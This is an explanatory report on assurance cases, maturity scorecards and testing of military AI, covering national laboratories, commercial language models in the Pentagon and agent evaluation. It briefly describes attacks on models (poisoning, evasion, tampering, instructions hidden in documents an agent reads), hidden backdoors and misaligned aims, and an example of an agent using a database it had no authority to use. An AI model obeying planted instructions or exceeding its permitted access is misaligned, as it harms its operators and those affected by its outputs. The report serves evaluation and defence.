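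Several fairly good sub-claims can also make a weak case. If the team is 90% confident in each of the five sub-claims and they are independent, it should be only 59% confident that all five are true. But basing the decision on such a figure would be unwise. Adler and Klaes cite a review of methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, which found "no plausible justification" for using them to decide which critical systems to deploy.

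Setting a minimum standard for each necessary sub-claim is simpler and safer. Which sub-claims are necessary depends on the argument. If the case relies on heat maps to help analysts reject false marks, and a trial shows that they don't help, the case fails. But if only developers used the heat maps, and the tests are strong without them, poor heat maps are no reason to refuse the detector.

### Biased authors and weak reviewers

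The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers may therefore try to show that a system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. Confirmation bias could lead even honest developers to choose tests that are unlikely to bring out the dangerous behaviour. For example, the detector's developers might take their test images from the two familiar training grounds because those images have the best labels.

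Searching for defeaters is meant to counteract this, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that cases often contain unstated assumptions, and that an unsystematic search can become superficial and depend on who does it. The paper organises known types of defeater to give reviewers a starting point. People writing a case can also list doubts that are easy to dismiss, which makes the case look more rigorous than it is. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each doubt with its possible impact, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including or dismissing it, so that a later reviewer can see, for example, that someone raised the desert problem and dismissed it as dust.

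AI may help produce defeaters, which are doubts about an assurance case, including ones its writers would rather not think of. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-written defeaters from an earlier study of two industrial cases, a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. People had reviewed those defeaters by hand, and the paper tries to automate that step too. This could save time, but any doubt that neither program identifies will still be missing, so automation works better as an addition to human review than as a replacement.

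#### When review becomes a formality

Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can easily become a rubber-stamping exercise. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) points out that most reviewers know the system less well than its developers do. Adler and Klaes found in discussions with industry and safety experts that reviewers also lack agreed, objective criteria for accepting a case, so different auditors may reach different verdicts on the same one. A reviewer who is unsure and short of time will find it easier to sign than to hold up a programme.

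*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers judge the remaining risk and decide which parts of a safety case are weakest before they read the developer's own assessment, because that assessment may influence theirs. DeepMind had listed defeaters (reasons its argument might fail) but maintained that its conclusion would hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind regarded the defeaters as acceptable residual risks. They objected that nobody can accept a safety case's residual risks while its defeaters are still unmitigated.

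Powell and Oswald suggest training reviewers, borrowing experts from other parts of government and publishing model cases that show what good evidence looks like. They also want checks from elsewhere in the public sector and secondments from industry, to stop agencies from assessing their own work. These are sensible remedies, but borrowed experts will not help much if a model's owner can still choose who reviews it, so someone outside the programme should make that choice.

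An agency can also test its reviewers. It could remove the desert results from the detector's case, leave in the 95% average, and send the case to ten reviewers who don't know about the change. If six of them approve it, the agency has learned that its reviewers' approval is weak evidence that a case is complete.

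## How do national laboratories judge whether AI can be trusted?

Long before they used machine learning, the three US nuclear-weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, had to judge systems they could not fully test. The United States stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons in 1992, and it would be too dangerous to set fire to a loaded bomber to see how the bomb responds. Engineers therefore rely heavily on computer simulations, which they check against smaller experiments.

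Sandia treats AI in much the same way. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI* (Acquesta, 2024) gives the main reasons: mistakes have serious consequences, data are often sparse and incomplete, and a model may have to make predictions about conditions that its data do not cover. For example, a laboratory looking for faults in ageing weapons may have only a few hundred measurements and almost no examples of failure, so it has to argue from partial evidence, as in an assurance case.

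### The scorecard for simulations

Sandia's methods for assessing AI grew out of a scorecard for simulations. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) introduced the scorecard, which assessors use to rate a simulation from level 0 to level 3 on six elements: geometry, physics, correctness of the code, numerical errors, agreement with experiments and treatment of uncertainty. Level 0 relies on personal judgment, and level 3 requires formal assessment and independent review. A project needs higher levels when a decision has serious consequences and depends heavily on the simulation.

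The levels measure how thoroughly people have examined a simulation, not how accurate it is. For example, engineers might rerun a simulation with weaker and stronger welds and find that the result varies a lot. Their uncertainty score rises from 0 to 1, and the person making the decision now knows about the problem, but the predictions are no more accurate than before. Oberkampf and colleagues found that users commonly misread a rising score as rising accuracy.

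The scorecard also caps the score for agreement with experiments at two levels above the lower of the scores for code errors and numerical errors. This is sensible because a simulation can match an experiment by luck if two errors cancel out.

### What changes with machine learning

A simulation starts from physical laws, and engineers use data to adjust and check it. A machine-learning model depends on data from the start, so Sandia had to change the scorecard. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* lists six new questions:

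- Do the data represent the cases that matter?
- Which physical phenomena must the model preserve, and does it capture them?
- Is the software sound?
- Can the people who use the model's answers get an explanation of them?
- Do its predictions agree with data it did not learn from?
- Which uncertainties can the team reduce, and which can it not?

The comparison with simulations is weakest where a model has to go beyond its data. Engineers have some reason to trust a simulation of a fire hotter than any they have tested, because energy is still conserved in that fire. They have no such reason to trust a neural network unless its developers build in the physics. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate almost any function, but Acquesta notes that this is not enough in practice, partly because training can get stuck on a poor solution.

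Developers can combine the two approaches by keeping the equations and training a network to correct what they leave out. Acquesta's example is an epidemic model. The correction can reduce the error from incomplete equations, but it adds uncertainty from the network's design, parameters and training. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues warn in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) that good practice in this field has lagged.

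Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project that applied the simulation workflow to the nuclear stockpile, using signals from tests that operate a component without destroying it. The team aimed to separate noise that no model can remove from uncertainty that a better model could reduce. A better model will not help if the sensor is the problem, so a laboratory can use this distinction to decide where to spend its money.

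### The trust calibration maturity model

Sandia's broadest scorecard for AI is the trust calibration maturity model. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) define trust as a user's willingness to rely on a system and trustworthiness as a property of the system. They want users to trust a system as much as it deserves and no more.

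Assessors first name the user, the user's job and the narrower task that the AI will help with. An analyst who checks whether a country is keeping to a nuclear agreement needs stronger evidence than a curious student who asks the same chatbot the same question. They then score the system on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Nobody knows it | Results exist for a similar task | Systematic results exist for the actual task, with some measure of uncertainty | Results cover every relevant aspect, including how well users do with the system |
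| Bias and robustness | No measurements | Testers know the main sources of bias and have measured at least one kind of bias and one of robustness | Testers have measured several kinds, and users know the biases and suitable conditions | Measurements cover all known relevant kinds and estimate the resulting error |
| Transparency | The system's workings are inaccessible or unknown | Users have a rough idea of how it produces outputs | Users have an approximate but faithful idea, based on systematic study | Users understand it accurately and receive the reasons for its outputs |
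| Safety and security | No protection | Some protection, which users cannot verify | Strong, red-teamed protection against misuse; only trusted parties see users' data | Protection against even sophisticated misuse; trusted parties handle all known threats |
| Usability | No interface, or one for developers | A basic interface with training or documentation | A usability-tested interface with full documentation | An interface that adapts to each analyst |

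Bias here mainly means statistical bias, though Steinmetz and colleagues also include historical biases in training data. Robustness covers changes in the data, the model and how the model is used.

A system must meet every requirement of a level to get that score. Assessors record the results in a grid with one row for each dimension and one column for each level, and write the supporting evidence in the boxes. Evidence that a system meets some requirements of a higher level goes further along the row, so users can see partial progress. There is no overall score. Level 4 is an aspiration for most systems, and a lower level may be the right target for a low-risk task.

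#### A chatbot and an earthquake detector

Steinmetz and colleagues scored ChatGPT, running GPT-4, as a source of answers about nuclear science for a nonproliferation analyst. They also scored a set of PhaseNet models, which detect when seismic waves arrive, for a specialist studying events in Italy.

| Dimension | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
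| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT ranked well on public tests, but those tests did not cover nuclear science. Steinmetz and colleagues found only one public set of nuclear questions, and it had 100 questions. ChatGPT could explain its answers afterwards, but it got a 1 for transparency because users could not inspect the model's internal values. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models, so the score is now useful only as an example of the method.

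PhaseNet's performance was better understood. It had a recall of 0.80 ± 0.05 on the relevant Italian data, so it found about four in five of the wave arrivals. It got a 1 for usability because its users need to know how to program. The researchers knew some sources of bias and had measured one kind, but PhaseNet still got a 1 for bias and robustness because they had not measured robustness, which level 2 also requires.

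That result depends on how Sandia grouped the dimensions. An April 2024 draft, Steinmetz's *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems*, had seven dimensions and separated bias from robustness and safety from security. Under the draft, PhaseNet would probably have scored 2 for bias and 1 for robustness, which is more informative to a user than a single score of 1.

The grid's evidence for ChatGPT's score of 2 for bias and robustness is also thin. It consists of warnings to users and seventh place in the LMSYS arena, a public ranking based on people's votes for the better of two answers. Popularity doesn't measure bias, so a stricter assessor who relied only on the grid could reasonably have given a 1.

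### Maturity levels for explanations

Sandia's separate levels for explainability are for scientific machine learning, in which a model replaces or assists a simulation. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, tie each level to the model's role in a decision:

| Level | Consequences and role of the model | Explanations | Review |
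|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low consequences, minimal role | None | Judgment only |
| 1 | Moderate consequences, some role | Some | Informal, within the laboratory |
| 2 | High consequences, large role | The team explains single outputs and the whole model, and checks the explanations | Formal, by laboratory staff outside the team |
| 3 | High consequences, decision based on the model | The team does the same comprehensively | Independent, by people outside the laboratory |

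Above level 0, teams that use a model people cannot readily interpret must justify choosing it over a simpler one. At higher levels, they must also rely less on the assumption that the model has learned scientifically reasonable relationships. At level 3, they can make no significant assumptions of that kind, a standard that looks almost impossible for a large neural network to meet.

An example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory shows why the explanations need to be checked. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) describes software that classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. Experts expected a good model to focus on vertical stripes. A model trained only on ordinary photographs sometimes produced heat maps with exactly those stripes, because it identified the spectrograms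 as curtains.

A reviewer who only compared the heat maps with the experts' expectations would have approved them. The team found the problem because it also looked at the model's answers. If the answer had been right, the mistake would have been much harder to notice.

Goode and colleagues acknowledge that explainability has no agreed standards and that researchers have given little attention to checking explanations. Their levels do not require tests with users, unlike the highest transparency level of the trust calibration model.

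### Testing a system with machine learning inside

The maturity models organise evidence that someone else has collected. Sandia has a method for collecting it, based on red-teaming. Smith, Martinez and colleagues divide the work into eight steps in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*.

The assessors agree on the goal and rules, assemble a team that includes machine-learning and attack specialists, and gather information about the system. They then look for every point where someone could affect the model, identify weaknesses and plan tests. After running the attacks and performance tests, they work out the effect on the mission and write a report with recommended fixes. They can return to an earlier step if they find a gap.

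The tests cover the software around the model, attacks on the model itself, and the model's performance. The software is easy to overlook. An attacker could change one line in the vehicle detector's settings to raise the threshold for showing a box from 0.5 to 0.95. The model would be unchanged and would pass all its old tests, but the analyst would see very few boxes. An attacker could also replace the saved model or alter the images before they reach the model.

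Attacks on the model include those in the Pentagon's manual (evasion, data poisoning and extracting information), as well as using the model for a harmful purpose. To assess performance, the team compares the training data with data from where the system will operate and, if possible, retrains the model independently. It reports results separately for important or poorly represented subgroups, which would expose the detector's poor performance in the desert.

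#### What the assessors need to see

Smith and colleagues rate the training data, the evaluation data and the model's source code as critical for judging performance, meaning that assessors cannot judge it satisfactorily without them. They rate the trained model as critical for studying attacks, and documentation and access to the developers as useful but not critical. These requirements are hard to meet when assessing a commercial product, because the supplier may refuse to share most of what is needed.

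Assessors may use substitutes where necessary, but their report must list what they could not assess and the risk this creates.

The method ends with a rating of high, medium or low risk in four areas: data, model evaluation, performance after deployment, and trust. To be rated low-risk for trust, a system needs explanations that an expert has verified, defences against attacks and a measure of uncertainty for its outputs. One of the three can be enough for a medium rating if the team has dealt with the aspects that matter most to the mission. A detector with good uncertainty estimates but no defence against decoys could therefore get a medium rating if the assessors thought decoys unlikely, which would be a bad assumption in a war.

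### Work at other laboratories

Anderson and colleagues also describe nuclear nonproliferation work at Los Alamos. The laboratory built a framework for comparing the accuracy and calibration of general-purpose image models on tasks such as classifying satellite scenes from different regions.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trained a language model, NukeLM, to sort scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines, which could help analysts follow other countries' nuclear research. The laboratory compared ways of estimating the model's uncertainty after tuning them to have similar calibration errors. One method, dropout, was slightly more accurate than another, hierarchical correlated belief matching (68.7% against 67.3%), and its sets of plausible answers contained the right one more often (83.3% against 79.5%). But dropout took 217 minutes to produce its estimates, while the other method took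 about a minute and a half. Dropout might still be worthwhile for sorting an archive, but it would be too slow for an analyst waiting for results.

Oak Ridge tested a method for making its signal classifier less sensitive to noise. At the lowest noise level in the results, accuracy rose from 84.38% to 87.50%, and at a higher level it rose from 25.00% to 40.62%. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the method can "greatly enhance" robustness. However, every percentage in the results is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test used only 32 signals. The first improvement would then be just one more signal classified correctly, and even the second, from 8 correct to 13, could be luck. The method may well work, but these results are weak evidence that it does.

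Lawrence Livermore has studied why familiar kinds of explanation fail on scientific data. In insideHPC's *Livermore Lab Team Boosts Trust in AI for Science* (2023), Livermore researcher Brian Gallagher points out that pictures of cats and bicycles have natural parts, such as whiskers and wheels, but his team's scientific data do not. A heat map of a microscope image may highlight a region that has no name or meaning, even to an expert.

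Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) expects an assurance case to contain evidence about both how people developed a system and the finished product. It does not use a maturity score. A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance. Dstl also recommends more assurance as exposure grows, which depends on how many systems are in use and for how long.

Suppose the vehicle detector causes one wrongful strike in every 10,000 hours of use. Three units that each use it for 100 hours should expect 0.03 wrongful strikes, while 2,000 units that each use it for 1,000 hours a year over five years should expect 1,000. The detector would receive the same scores under Sandia's trust model in both cases unless the assessors redefined the task, so an official using the model would have to consider the scale of use separately.

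### Research and actual deployment

Most of these methods are research or advice. In May 2024, Acquesta presented a certification process for trusted AI as a five-year goal. Sandia's explainability levels were still "proposed" in March 2025, according to Goode, Acquesta and colleagues' *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*. Smith and colleagues offer their tests as a starting point, and Steinmetz and colleagues suggest using their scores to prompt and structure conversations. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, by Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) at Pacific Northwest, collects the views of 15 laboratory experts to inform officials' decisions about priorities and funding, but it sets no rules for any system.

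The older scorecard for simulations has had more practical use. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) reports that customers were paying for such assessments as part of Sandia's yearly review of nuclear weapons. This does not show that Sandia uses the newer AI versions in the same way.

A good score also does not authorise anyone to use a system. If Sandia built the vehicle detector for the US Army, the Pentagon's rules on testing and approval would still apply. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive governs defence AI, whatever Dstl's guide recommends. Officials could use a laboratory's scores as evidence, but the trust model has no pass mark.

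### How much do the scores mean?

A detector that finds only 60% of vehicles could get a 3 for performance if testers had measured that figure carefully for the right task, while one that finds 95% would get a 1 if nobody had tested it. Scoring this way is useful because a commander can plan around a known weakness. But the commander also needs to see the detection rate, so Steinmetz and colleagues say that performance results can accompany the scores.

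The other dimensions make the scores harder to interpret. A system cannot get a 3 for safety and security unless it prevents misuse, so that score partly measures how good the system is. A row of 3s therefore reflects both how well evaluators know the system's performance and how well the system is protected. In 2013, Sandia removed the word "maturity" from the column headings of its simulation scorecard because people disliked its suggestion of a grade. The trust model's name uses the word again, and users will probably read a 4 as a good mark.

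#### Weighting

Steinmetz and colleagues do not weight the dimensions, because the importance of each depends on the task. PhaseNet's performance on its task was better understood, but ChatGPT has the higher average score (2.0 against 1.6), largely because of its pleasant interface.

Oberkampf and colleagues advise against averaging such scores but accept that managers will demand a summary, so they recommend giving the lowest, average and highest scores together. For ChatGPT, these would be 1, 2.0 and 3. The 1 gives a manager reason to ask what is wrong, but someone still has to decide whether poor transparency rules the system out.

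#### Would two assessors agree?

Experience with the simulation scorecard gives some reason for doubt. Hills and colleagues found significant inconsistencies between assessments, as well as concerns that the assessments had little effect. Sandia rewrote the scorecard's descriptions, trained assessors for nine hours and tried the new version on four projects, including one on the B61 nuclear bomb. The teams thought the process was valuable and communicated better with their customers, but they struggled to reach consensus, and some feedback was that the scorecard was too complicated and "too subjective".

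Hills and colleagues recommended scoring by teams that included customers, developers, analysts and experimenters. If a team could not agree, its chart would show the low, middle and high scores. In the trust model, "an expert familiar with the AI system" assigns the scores instead. This is quicker, but the expert may well be one of the system's developers, and one person's scores cannot show where others would disagree.

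A laboratory could measure agreement by asking two people to score the same systems independently. Counting matching scores is not enough, because assessors who give nearly everything a 2 will often agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of scores that match and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. Suppose two assessors agree on 70% of scores, and each gives 60% of them a 2, 20% a 1 and 20% a 3. By chance they would agree 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the time, so κ is 0.26/0.56, or about 0.46. Perfect agreement would give a κ of 1, and 0.46 is too low for an important decision to depend on the difference between a 2 and a 3. No such study of the trust model appears to be public.

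#### Do the scores predict failures?

There also appears to be no public study of whether systems with low scores later fail more often. A laboratory may have kept secret records of this, but outsiders have no evidence that a system scored 3 is safer to rely on than one scored 2.

A performance score is supposed to show how well people know a system, so counting how often the system surprises them is a fairer test than counting its failures. Failure counts could make better systems look worse, because laboratories aim for higher scores when the work is more dangerous, and because people notice failures in a well-monitored system that they would miss in a neglected one. Sandia could begin by checking whether PhaseNet's recall on later Italian earthquakes stays between about 0.75 and 0.85.

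## What changes when the system is a commercial general-purpose model?

A laboratory that trains its own earthquake detector knows which recordings it used and can keep the version it tested. An army that buys a large language model usually has neither advantage, because a company built the model for millions of customers and treats many of the details as trade secrets.

The biggest gap is in access to the training data. Auditors could trace the vehicle detector's reliance on hedges to two training grounds because they had the images. If an intelligence agency suspects that a commercial model slants its news summaries, it can't look up which newspapers the model learned from, so it can only compare outputs. The agency's test questions may also be in the training data already, which would inflate the scores. Smith and colleagues at Sandia rate training data as critical for judging performance,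 and by that standard hardly anyone outside the developer can judge such a model satisfactorily.

The model also comes without a clear operational design domain, so the buyer has to define one. The vehicle detector's domain can be described in a sentence, but a language model accepts any text, and the same model may be used to translate an intercept, draft a press release and write software. An agency might claim only that the model can summarise Russian news articles of up to 3,000 words for analysts who can read the originals. Testers can check that claim, but an officer can still use the model for something outside it, such as summarising a 90-page missile manual.

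Whether the version stays stable depends on where the model runs. An online service can switch to a new model overnight. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a Claude model on a Pentagon system doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what staff type into it. An upgrade means replacing it with a newly trained model, so the old test results no longer apply. If the old model is kept, its knowledge becomes outdated. For example, if a general takes command in September, a model trained in June will probably name his predecessor when asked who is in command.

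Suppliers also build in safeguards that may interfere with a government customer's work. In 2025 the US public-health agency, the CDC, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. National-security customers get a separate version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software can't block a request.

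### From chat portal to target lists

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 in connection with "various military operations", according to an appeals court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, as Vincent reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

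In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal intended for all three million of its military and civilian staff. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes an initial rollout with Google's Gemini, which staff could use for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon has since added ChatGPT and Grok. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

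The most consequential known use is in the Maven Smart System, a command and targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven during the 2026 campaign against Iran. It helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

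If a person spends ten minutes checking each target, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book, *Project Maven*, that gives a later rate of 5,000 targets in a day, which would take more than 100 people to check at the same pace. These figures measure speed, but they don't show how many targets were correct, how long anyone spent checking them, or how much of the work Claude did compared with the rest of Maven.

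### Thirty days from release to deployment

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told the CDAO to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can be in use "within 30 days of public release". Meeting that deadline became a primary criterion for buying models, along with the objectivity benchmarks. The department argued that models are getting smarter and more robust too quickly for the armed forces to rely on ones that are months old.

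Delaying a new model for testing can leave analysts with more errors. Suppose the current model gets 6% of its summaries wrong and the new one gets 3% wrong. If testers spend three months confirming the improvement, analysts will read twice as many wrong summaries in that time as they would have with the new model. But testers can't know before testing that the new model is better at this particular job, and a model that is better on average may still be worse at, say, reading grid references.

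Kane and Chaudhry treat the 30 days as a requirement to adopt each new model, and say the June 2026 presidential memorandum contains a similar one. The strategy's slightly looser wording calls for a schedule that "enables" deployment in that time, so the Pentagon could presumably still reject a model that failed its tests. But the strategy clearly puts pressure on testing, since it lists test and evaluation among the areas in which staff must remove "blockers".

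If eight suppliers each released a model every two months, testers would have 48 a year to assess, almost one a week. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff or equipment. They also argue that rushing could defeat its own purpose, because operators will avoid a model if nobody knows how it fails.

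In a 2025 benchmark cited to show how much reliability varies by task, leading models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Much newer models have replaced those, so the figures are out of date, but an agency still needs to test a model on the task the agency will use it for.

Thirty days is probably enough to test a tool that drafts routine letters, since a computer can rerun thousands of stored questions in a night. It is very short for a model that helps choose targets, because testers would also need to run trials with the officers who use it.

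### Who decides what the model may do?

The strategy also requires models free of any usage policy that "may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

A usage policy sets the conditions a customer accepts when buying a model. Anthropic had relaxed its policy to let the Pentagon use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. The company refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

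Anthropic gave technical and moral reasons for keeping its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also said that giving up these limits would contradict the values its founders built the company on.

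The supplier's limit on autonomous warfare is partly a statement of its product's operational design domain, the conditions in which the product is designed to work. Deleting the limit from the contract removes a legal obstacle but does not make the model more reliable, and a model can still be incapable of a lawful use. The Pentagon would have to determine whether the model is capable through its own tests, which Directive 3000.09 already requires for autonomous weapons.

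The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that commanders face uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The concern is reasonable even if the supplier cannot switch the model off, because a commander who has to consult a contract before an operation may lose time.

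On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its products. Anthropic refused, and President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using them. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from the department's systems within 180 days.

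#### What the evidence showed

The California court found little technical evidence for the declaration. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test every new Claude model before approving it, and that the government hadn't explained in its record why those tests would miss drift or hidden biases.

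Michael's worry about black boxes had some basis, because tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor, but it also applies to the other suppliers' models. By the government's own account, the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic. Neither side appears to have published results on how reliably Claude could control a weapon, which would be the most useful evidence for an assurance case.

#### Two courts, two answers

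On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Hegseth's declaration violated the procurement statute he had relied on.

Hegseth had also used a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged that decision in a different court. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision two to one. The majority said the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude in its information systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

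Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the judges to grant the request, but they do not appear to have decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. The eight companies that signed agreements in May accepted "lawful operational use".

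### The tests the government is building

In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited bids for an evaluation harness, which is software that connects to any supplier's model, runs a set of tests and writes a report. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (2026) describes the project, called Mystic Depot. The harness should handle agents, deliberate attacks and tests with people in the loop. It should also measure whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, which the vehicle detector example shows is far from certain.

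Bidders also had to propose a method for writing benchmarks. They would start with a mission, identify the abilities it needs, break these into measurable tasks and define how to score each one. For news summaries, one task might be to report which of two armies claimed to hold a town, and testers could score it against an answer two analysts had agreed on. The benchmarks had to be hard to game and use openly available models as a baseline.

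A harness like this would make the 30-day target much more realistic, because testers could reuse the tasks for every new model. Writing good tasks would still take experts a long time, and testers would have to replace any that leaked to suppliers. Bids were due by 24 March, but the government does not appear to have announced a winner.

NIST is building a civil counterpart, the AI Technology Evaluation. In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reported in July that it would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Companies have more trouble tuning a product to a test they haven't seen, as with NIST's face-recognition tests. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. The administration renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in 2025.

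Under its old name, the institute worked on a pilot with two nuclear-weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. According to Sandia, a joint team from the laboratories red-teamed a large language model for biosafety, as the October 2024 national security memorandum had requested. In such an exercise, specialists try to get a model to help with dangerous biological work. Government laboratories suit this well because their cleared staff can recognise a dangerous answer without publishing it. Sandia reports that the exercise itself was successful, but the model's results do not appear to be public.

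#### Secret tests before release

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model is first released to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider could catch a mistake. It recommends involving federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which already have cleared staff and don't depend on AI companies for money.

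The early access could also help the Pentagon by giving testers a head start on the 30 days after public release. But the order is about what malicious users could do with a model. A model might pass the biosafety and cyber tests because it can provide little information about viruses or hacking, and still be unreliable at identifying whether a convoy is military.

### How far can a buyer rely on a supplier's own safety case?

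An agency has reason to be cautious about relying on the safety frameworks and risk reports that suppliers publish, though it will be tempted to if it has 30 days to decide. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes. Developers can't interpret their models' internal workings, so they mostly observe how a model responds to chosen inputs, and some abilities and faults may appear only after deployment.

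A supplier may argue that its model poses little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This argument may hold only because the model isn't yet capable enough to do such harm. If so, it will stop holding once models become capable enough, and the Pentagon wants each new model because it can do more.

The public version of a report on a model's potential for catastrophic harm may leave out awkward examples, so a contract should give cleared government assessors the unpublished evidence. Even a flawless report of this kind would not show an army how often the model misreads intercepted messages.

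Some of the government's work with suppliers is secret too. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". Such measures may reduce the risk, but an official who doesn't know what they are can't use them as evidence in an assurance case.

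### Why an agent's test results may not last

An agent is a language model with memory, tools and a control program that lets it work through a task in many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that it had missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of Agent Network and its other priority AI projects.

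Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods can support such a promise. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 mainly American, British and NATO documents, and identified eight assumptions about the system that the practices rely on to give meaningful results. They argue that agents weaken all eight. Testers may have a clear claim and good data but still lack a sound argument that the agent will behave in the field as it did in the test.

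Task length is part of the problem. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error spoils the result, it will complete a ten-step task correctly 90% of the time, but a 40-step task only 67% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent. In practice, a small early mistake can change the steps that follow, so testers have to measure whole tasks. They also have to examine the steps the agent took, because it might report a convoy's position correctly after searching an ally's database that it had no authority to use.

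An agent also selects much of its own input. Testers can give the vehicle detector a fixed set of images, but an agent selects which reports to read and which sensors to query. An enemy could hide an instruction in a document that the agent is likely to find, and the model might follow it. A check on the document's format would not detect the instruction.

An agent's memory can make its test results out of date even if nobody changes the software. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that keeps track of ships for a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its own guesses along with real observations, without marking which are which. After three months its memory contains thousands of items that were not there during testing, but the version number is the same, so nothing prompts a retest. Testers could wipe the memory before each trial to keep the trials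 independent, but the results would then cover only a newly deployed agent.

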